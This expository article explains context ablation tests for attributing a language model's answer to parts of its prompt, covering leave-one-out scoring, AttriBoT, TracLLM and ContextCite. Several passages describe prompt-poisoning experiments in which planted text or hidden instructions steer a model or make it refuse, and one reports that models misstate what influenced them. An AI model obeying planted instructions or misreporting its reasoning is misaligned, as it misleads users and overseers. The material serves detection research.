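# Ablation tests of which context a language model's answer depends on

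## What it means to test a source by removing it

A context ablation test measures which parts of a prompt a language model's answer depended on. The tester removes one or more parts of the prompt, runs the model on the rest, and compares the probability of the original answer before and after. If the answer was nearly certain with a passage and very unlikely without it, the answer depended on that passage, at least in that prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "context attribution" for the general task of scoring the parts of a prompt by their influence on a generated statement. The approach borrows from older work that explained a classifier's output by deleting input features or leaving out training examples. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists the main uses as crediting sources, finding text that can safely be cut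 from a long prompt, and detecting some poisoning attacks, in which an attacker plants text in a document to steer the model's response.

Models' own reports of what they relied on are unreliable. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested eleven frontier models on questions that included a user's suggested answer. When the suggestion influenced a model's answer, nine of the eleven acknowledged the influence only 1% to 31% of the time. Removing a source gives evidence that does not depend on the model's own account.

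### The probability of a response

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. To generate a response, software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the response ends. The same model can also score a response that already exists. One feeds it the prompt followed by the response and notes, at each position, the probability it assigned to the token that actually comes next. If the prompt consists of a context $C$ and a question $Q$, and the response $R$ consists of the tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$, then the probability of the whole response is a product:

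$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, the log-probability of the response:

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability (with natural logarithms) of −0.105 − 0.223 − 0.693, or about −1.02. Researchers prefer logarithms partly because the product of many numbers below one can be tiny. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.00003 but a log-probability of about −10.5. Differences between log-probabilities are also easy to interpret because they correspond to ratios of probabilities. A fall of 0.69 means the probability halved, and a fall of 2.3 means it fell to a tenth. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a sentence as relevant to a statement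 if removing the sentence changes the statement's probability by a factor of at least two.

In this form of the test, the tester keeps the original response and calculates how probable it would have been given the shortened prompt, without generating a new response. To test a single sentence of a long answer, the tester multiplies only the probabilities of that sentence's tokens and leaves everything the model wrote before it in place.

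### Sources, ablation vectors and f(v)

Much of the interest in these tests comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds documents relevant to a question in an external collection, and software adds them to the prompt along with the question. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) point out in *AttriBoT* that a reader can inspect the retrieved documents, but the model generally gives no direct indication of which part of them influenced the response. For Hotpot QA, a dataset of questions that need facts from several documents, Cohen-Wang and colleagues list each document's title and content in the prompt, then put the question at the end.

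The first step is to divide the context into *sources*, the parts that will each receive a score. A source can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a single word. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences, which gives an average of 42 sources per context in the Hotpot QA dataset and 166 per Wikipedia article in TyDi QA, where the longest article has 872. Some prompts have no obvious divisions, so someone has to choose them. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, give the example of a prompt that asks what the lunar phases are and what a lunar eclipse is, and requests an explanation for a five-year-old. They treat the two questions as one source and the request about style as another.

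Suppose the context has $d$ sources. An *ablation vector* $v$ is a list of $d$ zeros and ones, with a zero for each source to leave out and a one for each source to keep. Write $\text{ABLATE}(C, v)$ for the context that remains. The quantity at the centre of all these tests is

$$f(v) = p(R \mid \text{ABLATE}(C, v), Q)$$

which is the probability of the original response when the model receives only the sources that $v$ keeps. The question $Q$ always stays, and $R$ is always the response to the full context, so $f(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ is the probability of the response in the prompt that produced it. In practice Cohen-Wang and colleagues join the remaining sentences into one string and use that as the context. For Hotpot QA they keep a document's title as long as at least one of its sentences survives.

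A context with $d$ sources has $2^d$ ablation vectors, which is eight for three sources and more than four trillion for a Hotpot QA context of average length. Any practical method therefore has to run only a small number of them. The simplest choice is to leave out one source at a time, which takes one run of the model per source and one more for the full context.

### Necessity and sufficiency

An example with three sources is small enough to write out in full. Suppose the question is "In what year did the Harnfield bridge open?" The town is invented, so no model could have learned the answer in training. The search component returns three passages. Passage 1 describes the ferry that crossed the river before the bridge. Passage 2 gives 1931 as the year the bridge opened to traffic. Passage 3 gives 1928 as the year the council approved the money for it. The model answers "1931". The numbers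 in the table are illustrative and don't come from an actual model.

| Passages kept | $v$ | $f(v)$ | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 1, 1) | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 0, 1) | 0.02 | 3.81 |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| 1 only | (1, 0, 0) | 0.01 | 4.50 |
| 2 only | (0, 1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 3 only | (0, 0, 1) | 0.03 | 3.40 |
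| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0.01 | 4.50 |

A source is *necessary* if the model no longer gives the answer without it. Removing passage 2 cuts the probability of "1931" from 0.90 to 0.02. Removing passage 3 barely changes the probability, and removing passage 1 raises it slightly, as can happen when a passage was only a distraction. A source is *sufficient* if the model still gives the answer when only that source remains. Passage 2 alone gives a probability of 0.88, close to the 0.90 from the full context, while each of the other passages alone gives a much lower one.

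Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turn the two questions into scores for any set of sources $E$:

$$\text{drop}(E) = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus E, Q)$$
$$\text{hold}(E) = \log p(R \mid E, Q) - \log p(R \mid C, Q)$$

Here $C \setminus E$ is the context without $E$. Passage 2 has a drop of 3.81 and a hold of −0.02, while passage 3 has a drop of 0.06 and a hold of −3.40. Chuang and colleagues add the two scores, which cancels the term for the full context, and use the sum as a reward to pick the best of several candidate citations. The sum is 3.78 for passage 2 and −3.34 for passage 3.

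A source can be necessary for an answer without being sufficient, or the reverse. One of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' Hotpot QA examples asks which artist has worked with King Crimson and also released a solo album in 2011. The answer, Steven Wilson, draws on text about his album and text about his work with King Crimson, and both were among the highest-scoring parts of the context. A reader who needs both facts cannot get the answer from either text alone, so each text may be necessary without being sufficient. When two passages state the same fact, either would be sufficient, so removing just one changes little.

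Sufficiency also needs a baseline. Suppose that Harnfield were real and the model had learned the opening date in training, so that the bottom row of the table read 0.88. Passage 1, which is about a ferry, might then score as well on hold as passage 2. To account for this, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, test four conditions: no context, the full context, the context without the $k$ highest-scored sources, and those $k$ sources alone. They measure how often the model answers correctly instead of the probability of one response, and divide the changes in accuracy by the gain that the full context brings over no context. If accuracy is 40% with no context, 80% with all of it, 70% with the top sources alone and 60% with the top sources removed, then the top sources recover three quarters of the gain and removing them loses half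 of it. The combined score is the geometric mean of the two fractions, here about 0.61, so a set of sources that does well on only one of them scores poorly.

In these tests, "necessary" means necessary for a particular model, which may differ from what the task logically requires. In *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), the experimenters took linguistic puzzles and deleted material that a solver should need. Frontier models rarely declined to answer, and they did at least as well on the puzzles that a judge confirmed as damaged as they did on the originals. The models may have memorised the puzzles, used general knowledge of languages, or found a route to the solution that the puzzle's designer did not intend. The experiment was not meant to decide between these explanations.

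### Causing a statement and supporting it

Worledge and colleagues introduced a distinction, adopted by most later work on the subject, between two kinds of attribution. *Corroborative* attribution identifies the sources that support a statement, whether by containing it word for word, paraphrasing it, or logically implying it. These are relations between texts, so the same sources would support the statement whichever model produced it. *Contributive* attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to produce the statement, and these can differ between models.

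Their formal definition of contributive attribution covers only training data. It compares the model with a counterfactual one trained without the source. For text in the prompt, they suggest in an appendix using what the model would have produced if the source had not been in the prompt. A context ablation test estimates this, and it takes far less compute because it needs only another pass through the same model instead of a new round of training.

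The two kinds of attribution disagree most sharply when a model misreads something. Suppose the search for the Harnfield question had missed passage 2, and the model, given only passages 1 and 3, answered "1928" with probability 0.70. Passage 3 gives 1928 as the year the council approved the money. Neither passage supports the claim that the bridge opened that year, so a corroborative method finds no source. But removing passage 3 might cut the probability of "1928" to 0.02, so a contributive method would name passage 3, which is where someone correcting the error should look. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this kind of case to explain why they chose contributive attribution.

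They also found a stranger case. In a test of poisoning attacks, they inserted text into Wikipedia articles to make a small model, Phi-3-mini, refuse to summarise them. For the article on Tupper Lake, in New York State, the highest-scored source was an ordinary sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire in front of the United Nations building. The model refused even without the inserted text. A search for supporting text would have found nothing, because no sentence can support a refusal the way a passage supports a date.

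Conversely, a passage can support a statement without having caused it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that when a retrieved document overlaps with a model's training data, the model can produce text that agrees with the document entirely from memory, and the output looks the same as if the model had used the document. This matters because a citation implies both that the passage supports the statement and that the passage produced it, as Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) point out in *Cited but Unused*. A citation is "post-rationalised" if only the first is true.

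A passage can support an answer that the model would have given without it. Whether such a passage should score near zero depends on what "contribute" means. Trinh and colleagues distinguish between whether the passage's text contributed to the response and whether the knowledge in it did. A score near zero is right for the text but misleading for the knowledge, because the response does rest on that knowledge. Removal tests measure the contribution of the text. Even for that purpose, Abbas and colleagues caution that a small drop after removal shows the answer could have come from another passage or the model's training, but does not establish where it did come from.

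### The prompt with a hole in it

These tests assume that the shortened prompt differs from the original only in lacking some information, but removing a source can also change the meaning of the text that remains. In their discussion of limitations, Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a context that reads "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John. The new context lacks a fact about Charlie and adds a false one about John, and either could change the response.

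Longer contexts raise a broader form of the worry. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method runs the model on versions of the context in which each sentence is dropped at random with probability one half. In their example of a 98-sentence context about the weather in Antarctica, a typical version keeps about 49 sentences, with gaps throughout. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote to be read whole, so such a prompt may be off-distribution, meaning unlike the text that the model was trained on or normally receives. The model's probabilities on these prompts may then be a poor guide to how it used the intact context. Deletion is one removal operator, or way of taking a source out, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention a placeholder as an alternative.

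The effect of removing a source can also depend on the context that remains. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a system instructed to answer only from the context. Given three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 attempts, yet it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no passages and a necessarily different instruction. Deleting the one useful passage from a set of retrieved documents can leave a prompt much like the off-topic one. The fall in the answer's probability would then partly reflect the instruction to answer only from the context, as well as the missing evidence.

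The objection is stronger against small falls than large ones. In the Harnfield table, an awkward join between two passages is a poor explanation for a fall from 0.90 to 0.02. It would be a reasonable explanation for a fall from 0.90 to 0.80, so a tester who saw only that smaller fall could not tell whether the passage mattered or the prompt merely read oddly without it.

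## Removing one source at a time, and what it costs

Leaving out one source at a time gives each source $s_i$ a *leave-one-out score*, which is the fall in the log-probability of the original response when that source alone is missing:

$$\text{LOO}(s_i) = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, Q)$$

This is the drop score of a set that contains only $s_i$. The first term is the same for every source, so computing it takes one pass through the model, but the second needs a separate pass for each source. A context with $d$ sources therefore needs $d + 1$ passes, or 43 for an average Hotpot QA context.

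Researchers also compute the score for agents, systems in which a model takes a series of actions such as running searches or calling tools. The sources are then the earlier steps, and the response is the action to explain. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) divides each log-probability by the number of tokens in the action. This makes scores easier to compare between long and short actions but doesn't change how the sources rank for any one action. In *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), the sentence with the highest leave-one-out score was a correct one in 81% of test cases, and the five highest-scoring sentences always included a correct one.

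Some tests generate new answers after each removal instead of scoring the old one, which takes more computation. *Did the Model Use That?* treats this regeneration as the reference standard for whether a piece of information influenced an answer, but the procedure took eight extra generations per answer with only two candidate pieces. It also works only if a piece can be removed without changing the task, which is easy for a user's suggestion but hard for a system prompt or a tool's output partway through an agent's work.

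### Why the cost grows so quickly

A pass through a model with $P$ parameters takes roughly $2P$ arithmetic operations per token. If each source has $T$ tokens, every shortened prompt has $T(d-1)$ of them, and there are $d$ shortened prompts. Ignoring the question and the response, which are usually short, the total is

$$2PT\,d\,(d-1)$$

This total leaves out the pass on the full context, since the software can save those probabilities while the model generates the response. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a context of 40 sentences of 30 tokens each, the total is about 6.6 quadrillion operations, or 39 times as many as processing the context once.

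Because $d$ appears twice in the formula, doubling the length of a context roughly quadruples the computation. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) timed leave-one-out scoring with an 8-billion-parameter model on long documents split into 100-word passages. It took 192 seconds per document on a dataset whose documents average about 11,200 words, and 464 seconds on one averaging about 18,400. Documents in the second dataset were 1.6 times as long and took 2.4 times as long to score, not far from the 2.7 the formula predicts.

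The passes don't depend on each other, so software can run many at once. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) did this to prune a model's written reasoning one token at a time. Running passes in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation, and the procedure still became increasingly computationally demanding for texts longer than about a thousand tokens.

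### How AttriBoT reduces the cost

AttriBoT, built by Liu and colleagues, combines four techniques to reduce the computation needed for leave-one-out scoring. For a context of ten four-sentence paragraphs, exact leave-one-out scoring takes 40 passes of 39 sentences each, so the model processes 1,560 sentences in total.

At each layer, a transformer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token, which later tokens use when they attend to it. These vectors depend only on the token and the text before it. Removing sentence 30 therefore leaves the keys and values of sentences 1 to 29 unchanged, so the software can cache and reuse them. Only the sentences after the removed one need processing again. That is 39 sentences when sentence 1 is removed, 38 when sentence 2 is removed, and so on down to none when sentence 40 is removed. The total is 780 sentences, half of the 1,560 processed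 without caching.

The software first removes one paragraph at a time and scores each. It then joins the highest-scoring paragraphs into a shorter context and removes one sentence at a time from that. In the example, the first stage takes ten passes over 36 sentences each, which process 360 sentences. If two paragraphs are kept, scoring their eight sentences takes eight passes over seven sentences each, which adds 56. The total is 416, which makes the method 3.75 times as fast as exact scoring.

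The large model, called the target, writes the response. A smaller model from the same family, called the proxy, then does all the scoring by calculating how probable that response would be under each shortened prompt. Scoring with an 8-billion-parameter proxy instead of a 70-billion-parameter target cuts the computation by a factor of 8.75.

The proxy scores every source, the software prunes all but the highest-scoring ones from the context, and the target rescores those that remain. With the 8-billion-parameter proxy and ten sentences left, this is 5.8 times as fast as exact scoring. It is slower than using the proxy alone, but the final scores come from the target.

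In the general formulas, $H$ is the number of sources in a group, $\beta$ is the fraction of groups kept, $P'$ is the number of parameters in the proxy, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of sources that remain after pruning.

| Technique | Speed-up over exact scoring | In the 40-sentence example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caching | $2$ | 2 | Nothing |
| Paragraphs first | $\dfrac{H(d-1)}{(\beta^2 H + 1)d - \beta H - H}$ | 3.75 | A paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores |
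| Proxy | $\dfrac{P}{P'}$ | 8.75 | Effects transfer from one model to another |
| Proxy pruning | $\dfrac{P(d-1)}{(\alpha^2 P + P')d - \alpha P - P'}$ | 5.8 | The proxy ranks the important sources near the top |

If the number of groups or sources kept stays fixed as the context grows, the speed-up from scoring paragraphs first approaches $H$, and the speed-up from pruning approaches $P/P'$. The techniques can also be combined. In the example, scoring paragraphs first with a 1-billion-parameter proxy would be about 260 times as fast, and caching would nearly double that.

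Caching is the only one of the four that is exact, apart from rounding errors, which caused tiny differences in the scores Liu and colleagues measured. Their speed-up in practice was about 1.6 times instead of 2.

Scoring paragraphs first assumes that the effects of removing individual sentences add up, which they don't always do. If an answer needs two facts from the same paragraph, removing either one may be enough to lose the answer, so adding the two sentence scores counts the same loss twice. If two sentences in the paragraph state the same fact, removing either changes little, and the sum is near zero even though the whole paragraph may have a high score. In both cases the paragraph would probably be kept, because its own score is high. But sentences that repeat a fact would then score near zero, as they would under exact scoring, and Liu and colleagues advise users to remove duplicates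 beforehand. This method and proxy pruning also compute the final scores in a shortened context, so they assume that the discarded text would not have changed those scores.

A small proxy model can also mislead if it hasn't learned a fact that the target model learned in training, because it would then depend on a passage that the target could do without.

### How close the approximations come

Liu and colleagues tested AttriBoT on two target models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. The proxies had 1 to 8 billion parameters for Llama and 0.5 to 32 billion for Qwen. The tests used about a thousand questions from each of three datasets: Hotpot QA, SQuAD 2.0 (questions about Wikipedia articles) and QASPER (questions about research papers). The sources were sentences in Hotpot QA and SQuAD 2.0, and paragraphs in QASPER.

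The experiments measured how well AttriBoT reproduces the target model's own exact leave-one-out scores, whatever their faults. Most sources in a context have almost no effect on the response, so Liu and colleagues checked only whether a method found the few that do. They identified those few with a statistical outlier test, which measures how many standard deviations the highest score in the context lies above the mean and counts it as an outlier if that distance passes a threshold. The test then sets that score aside and repeats with the next highest.

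Each approximate method ranks all the sources, and *average precision* measures how near the top it places the outliers. Each outlier gets a score, which is the share of outliers among the sources ranked at or above it, and average precision is the mean of these scores. If a context has two outliers and a method ranks them first and fourth, their scores are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. Mean average precision is the mean of this value over all the questions in a dataset.

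Liu and colleagues also tested the assumptions on Hotpot QA with the Llama target. Paragraph scores correlated at 0.97 with the sums of their sentences' scores. Sentence scores from the 8-billion-parameter proxy correlated at 0.94 with the target's, and those from the smallest proxy at 0.88. When most scores are close to zero, a few large ones largely determine the correlation, so these figures are good evidence that the methods agree on the important sources but weak evidence about how they rank the rest.

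Proxies that kept half of the sources retained about 90% of the target's outliers. The 8-billion-parameter proxy retained 85% when it kept only the top ten sources. The target rescores only the sources that the proxy keeps, so rescoring cannot recover the outliers that the proxy discards.

With the techniques combined, AttriBoT was at times more than 300 times as fast as exact scoring, while still matching the target's scores better than earlier attribution methods. At that speed, scoring the sources took about a thirtieth of the computing time needed to generate the response. With the Qwen target, however, adding up the model's attention to each source worked unusually well, and AttriBoT was no longer the best choice at every level of compute. Proxies from a different family than the target did somewhat worse, for example when a Mistral model was the proxy for Llama.

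In Hotpot QA, human annotators marked the sentences that support each answer. Measured against these annotations, a version of AttriBoT that was 300 times as fast reached about 90% of the mean average precision of exact scoring. Agreement with annotators shows that a method finds supporting text (corroborative attribution), so this agreement can't replace comparison with the target model's own scores.

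The contexts in these experiments were fairly short, averaging between 38 and 50 sources. Liu and colleagues cut the SQuAD articles to ten paragraphs and excluded QASPER papers with 60 or more, because exact scores on longer texts would have taken too long to compute. The experiments therefore give no direct evidence about contexts with hundreds of sources, where the savings matter most.

### Searching a long context

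TracLLM, which Wang and colleagues introduced, scores large pieces first, as AttriBoT does, but takes the idea further. It aims to find the $K$ passages that contributed most to an output, for instance after an attacker has planted text in a document. It repeatedly splits the context in half until it has more than $K$ groups. It then scores each group, keeps the $K$ highest-scoring ones, splits those in half, and repeats until every group is a single passage.

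Suppose there are 200 passages and $K$ is 5. The software starts with 8 groups of 25. It scores them, keeps 5, and splits those into 10 groups of 12 or 13. Four more rounds of splitting bring it down to single passages. Over the six rounds of scoring, it evaluates at most 58 groups.

Wang and colleagues score the groups with Shapley values, which they estimate by adding the groups to an empty context one at a time, in several random orders, and measuring how much each addition raises the probability of the output. The usual Shapley estimate averages a group's increases over all the orders. TracLLM averages only the largest increases, for example the top 20%, because a passage that completes a chain of reasoning has a large effect only when the rest of the chain is already in the context.

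With five random orders, TracLLM needs about 290 runs of the model to score the 58 groups, compared with 1,000 to estimate Shapley values for all 200 passages directly. Leave-one-out scoring, which removes one passage at a time, needs only 201 runs here and usually needs fewer than TracLLM.

To compare the methods, Wang and colleagues hid a malicious instruction at five random places in each of 100 long documents and measured how well each method found the passages that contained it. These are the results on MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that need facts from several paragraphs, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

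| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| Shapley values, estimated directly | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |

Leave-one-out scoring did badly largely because four copies of the instruction remained whenever the tester removed one. In the same table, running the model on each passage alone, which tests only sufficiency, found the planted text as well as TracLLM did in about a hundredth of the time. Each copy of the instruction could produce the attacker's answer without the others, so testing combinations had no advantage.

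Testing passages one by one would miss two that produce an output only when combined. Wang and colleagues give the example of one planted text that names Bob's favourite phrase and another that tells the model to output that phrase. Neither works alone, but Shapley values would credit both. They also prove that TracLLM finds every responsible passage in two idealised cases, provided $K$ is at least the number of responsible passages. In the first case, the output appears only if all of those passages are present, and in the second, it appears if any one of them is.

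Even with the search, the method is slow for everyday use. *AttnTrace* (2025) puts TracLLM's running time at hundreds of seconds per response.

### Newer ways to use fewer runs

Another approach is to choose each removal based on the results so far. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, update an estimate of each segment's relevance after every run and use it to pick which combination to try next. This avoids running combinations that are unlikely to be informative.

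One can also do the extra computation once, during training. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a function that learns from removals on many examples to predict the effect of removals on new ones. *Did the Model Use That?* instead uses the results of re-running to train the language model itself to give its answer and name what influenced it in a single response. Both methods predict what a removal test would show without running one.

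*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* provides a proof of how many runs are enough, which the other methods lack. It gives each source a weight from 0 (fully visible to the model's attention) to 1 (completely hidden). Hiding a source completely corresponds to leaving it out while the remaining tokens keep their positions. The log-probability of the response is then a smooth function of the weights, and the algorithm approximates it with a Taylor series around the intact prompt.

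A single backward pass gives the linear term of the series for every source at once. The algorithm estimates the higher terms from derivatives along random directions that change all the weights together. The proof assumes *stability*, meaning that the terms shrink quickly as their order rises. Under that assumption, only a limited number of sources can have large estimation errors. The algorithm identifies the likely ones and reruns the model with each one removed in turn. The number of reruns depends on the acceptable error and doesn't grow with the number of sources.

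The guarantee is less useful in practice than this suggests. With the constants in the proof, an error tolerance of 1/16, on a scale set by the stability assumption, and a 99% chance of success would take about 19,500 runs. The method therefore saves runs only if the context has more sources than that, as it might if every token of a long prompt were a source. Each run also takes more compute than an ordinary pass, because it computes several orders of derivatives.

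The experiment used far fewer runs but was very small. A 1-billion-parameter model answered a question about 12 short invented news items, only one of which contained the answer. The higher-order terms shrank, as stability requires. But the researchers computed the exact score of the item with the answer and used the random directions to estimate scores only for the other 11, so the experiment didn't test the estimates on a source that mattered. They note that with 12 sources, removing each one in turn may be faster.

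## Fitting a simple model to random removals

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes about half of the sources at once, at random, instead of one at a time, and repeats this a few dozen times. It then fits a *surrogate model*, a simple formula that predicts how probable the original response would be under any combination of removals. The numbers in the formula become the scores. The procedure has five steps:

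1. Draw $n$ ablation vectors at random, tossing a fair coin for each source to decide whether it stays.
2. Run the model on each shortened context and record $f(v)$, the probability of the original response.
3. Convert each probability to a logit, a scale with no upper or lower limit.
4. Fit a linear formula to the results with LASSO, a form of regression that sets many of the weights to exactly zero.
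5. Read each source's weight as its score.

The linear formula is

$$\hat{g}(v) = b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if source $j$ stays and 0 if it goes. The constant $b$ is the prediction for an empty context, and the weight $w_j$ is the amount that source $j$ adds whenever it is present, whatever else is there.

### From probabilities to logits

A sum of weights can come to any number, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The logit removes this mismatch:

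$$g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$$

The fraction is the odds of the response, so a probability of 0.9 gives odds of 9 to 1 and a logit of 2.20. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and 0.01 has a logit of −4.60.

When a probability is small, $1 - f(v)$ is close to 1 and the logit is almost the same as the log-probability. Long statements usually have tiny probabilities, so the choice of scale hardly matters for them. It matters for short answers that the model is nearly sure of. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to the log-probability, but it adds 2.31 to the logit, exactly as much as a rise from 0.001 to 0.01. Small changes near certainty can therefore influence the fit as much as changes that decide whether the answer appears.

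### A fit with three sources

The Harnfield example has three passages, and the model's answer, "1931", comes from passage 2. Suppose the coin tosses produced the first four contexts in the table below. The tester fits the formula to those four and keeps the other four to check it.

| Passages kept | Used for | $f(v)$ | Logit | Predicted logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | fitting | 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
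| 1 only | fitting | 0.01 | −4.60 | −4.60 |
| 2 only | fitting | 0.88 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 3 only | fitting | 0.03 | −3.48 | −3.48 |
| 2 and 3 | checking | 0.92 | 2.44 | 2.65 |
| 1 and 3 | checking | 0.02 | −3.89 | −3.93 |
| 1 and 2 | checking | 0.85 | 1.73 | 1.54 |
| none | checking | 0.01 | −4.60 | −4.14 |

This draw makes the arithmetic easy. Each passage appears in two of the four contexts, and each pair of passages appears together in exactly one. The weight of a passage is then the average logit with it minus the average logit without it. For passage 2, that is

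$$w_2 = \frac{2.20 + 1.99}{2} - \frac{-4.60 - 3.48}{2} = 2.09 + 4.04 = 6.13$$

The same calculation gives −0.46 for passage 1 and 0.66 for passage 3. With the constant $b$ set to −4.14, the formula matches the four fitted results exactly. Passage 2's weight of 6.13 means that adding it multiplies the odds of "1931" by about 460.

Four unknowns can always match four results, so the perfect fit in the first four rows is not evidence that the simple model is accurate. The last four rows test its accuracy, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) there, the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and result, is 0.27. This is small next to the gap of about six between contexts with passage 2 and contexts without it.

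### How LASSO copes with more sources than runs

In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example about the weather in Antarctica, the context has 98 sentences, so the formula has 99 unknowns, but the method uses only 32 runs. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared errors, therefore has no unique solution. Countless sets of weights reproduce all 32 results exactly, and most of them would predict the results of other removals badly.

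LASSO picks among them by charging for weight. It chooses $b$ and $w$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( g(v^{(i)}) - \hat{g}(v^{(i)}) \right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

where $v^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th ablation vector. The first term measures the errors and the second is the penalty. Every unit of weight costs $\lambda$, so a source earns a weight only if that weight reduces the error term by more than it costs. If even the first small step away from zero fails to pay for itself, the weight stays at exactly zero.

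In the Harnfield fit, the penalty moves each weight towards zero by $4\lambda$, stopping at zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.01$, which would change the three weights only slightly, to −0.42, 6.09 and 0.62. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the weights of passages 1 and 3 would become zero and that of passage 2 would be 5.33. A larger penalty gives a shorter list of sources but understates the effect of those that remain.

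The penalty is reasonable only if most sources have little effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this on 1,000 examples from each of two datasets, CNN DailyMail (news articles to summarise) and Natural Questions (questions about Wikipedia articles). They counted the sentences whose removal changed a statement's probability at least twofold, and often found few even when the context was long. The count may be slightly too low, because removing one sentence can have little effect when another repeats the same fact. On the same datasets, LASSO predicted the results of new random removals more accurately than ordinary least squares when both were fitted to only a few runs.

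For the Antarctica answer, two sentences received most of the weight. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted the predicted logits of random removals against the actual ones, the points formed four clusters, one for each combination of those two sentences present or absent. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects, as a linear formula requires.

### Why the number of runs grows slowly

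A leave-one-out run gives information about one source, while a random removal gives some information about every source, because each one is either present or absent. After 32 random removals, each source has been present about 16 times and absent about 16 times, and the tester can compare the two groups of runs.

Finding a few important sources among many also takes fewer tests than one might expect. There are 4,753 ways to choose two sentences from 98. A well-chosen yes-or-no question can halve the possibilities, so 13 answers are enough in principle to identify the right pair. With 10,000 sentences there are about 50 million pairs, but 26 answers would do. Random removals are not ideal questions, but the same logarithmic growth holds for them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theorem about sparse regression under which the number of runs needed is of order

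$$k \log d$$

where $k$ is the number of sources that matter and $d$ is the total number. The theorem applies because the tester controls the removals. Tossing a separate coin for each source ensures that no two sources consistently appear or disappear together, so the regression can tell their effects apart.

The number 32 came from experiments, not from the formula, which leaves out a constant factor. The formula also implies that runs must increase in proportion to $k$, so a summary that draws on 20 sentences needs about ten times as many runs as an answer that draws on two. And it assumes that the logit is close to a linear function of a few sources. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* objects to surrogate methods in general on the same grounds, because they can fail when parts of the context interact.

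Two later experiments show how much the number of runs matters. *TokenShapley* (2025) tested ContextCite on tracing a model's answer to the right value in a long list of keys and values, which a plain text search can do perfectly. With 8 random runs, ContextCite correctly traced 83% of a Llama 3 model's answers and 81% of a Mistral model's. With 64 runs, it traced all of them correctly. This task is close to the easiest possible case, because the answer depends on only one place in the context.

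*Tokengeist* (2026) describes a harder case, tracing statements back through long conversations between users and agents, where the correct sources form a chain over several turns. One set of conversations had a median of 77 sentences, and the experimenters fitted ContextCite with 64 runs. It gave non-zero weights to only a few sources, which the experimenters think is why it was poor at finding earlier parts of the chain. They also describe the fit as underdetermined because it had fewer runs than sentences, but the same was true of the Antarctica example, where the fit worked well. The more likely problem is that more sources matter in a chain, and the penalty discards some of them.

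### LIME, Kernel SHAP and datamodels

ContextCite borrows from earlier methods for explaining classifiers, including LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME switches off random features of an input, such as words, records how the classifier's score changes, and fits a sparse linear formula to the results with LASSO. It uses a *similarity kernel*, a rule that gives runs more weight in the fit when their inputs are closer to the original, so the formula describes the classifier's behavior near that input.

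ContextCite weights all runs equally, so its formula is meant to predict the result of any combination of removals, including those that leave very little of the context. A source's weight is roughly its average effect over contexts that keep about half of the other sources. The weight can differ from the source's leave-one-out score, which is its effect in the full context. In the Harnfield example the two are close. Removing passage 2 from the full context lowers the logit by 6.09, and the passage's fitted weight is 6.13. They would differ more if the model used a sentence only when some other sentence was missing.

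Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is LIME with one particular kernel. If $|v|$ is the number of sources that a run keeps, the run's influence on the fit is

$$\pi(v) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|v|}\,|v|\,(d - |v|)}$$

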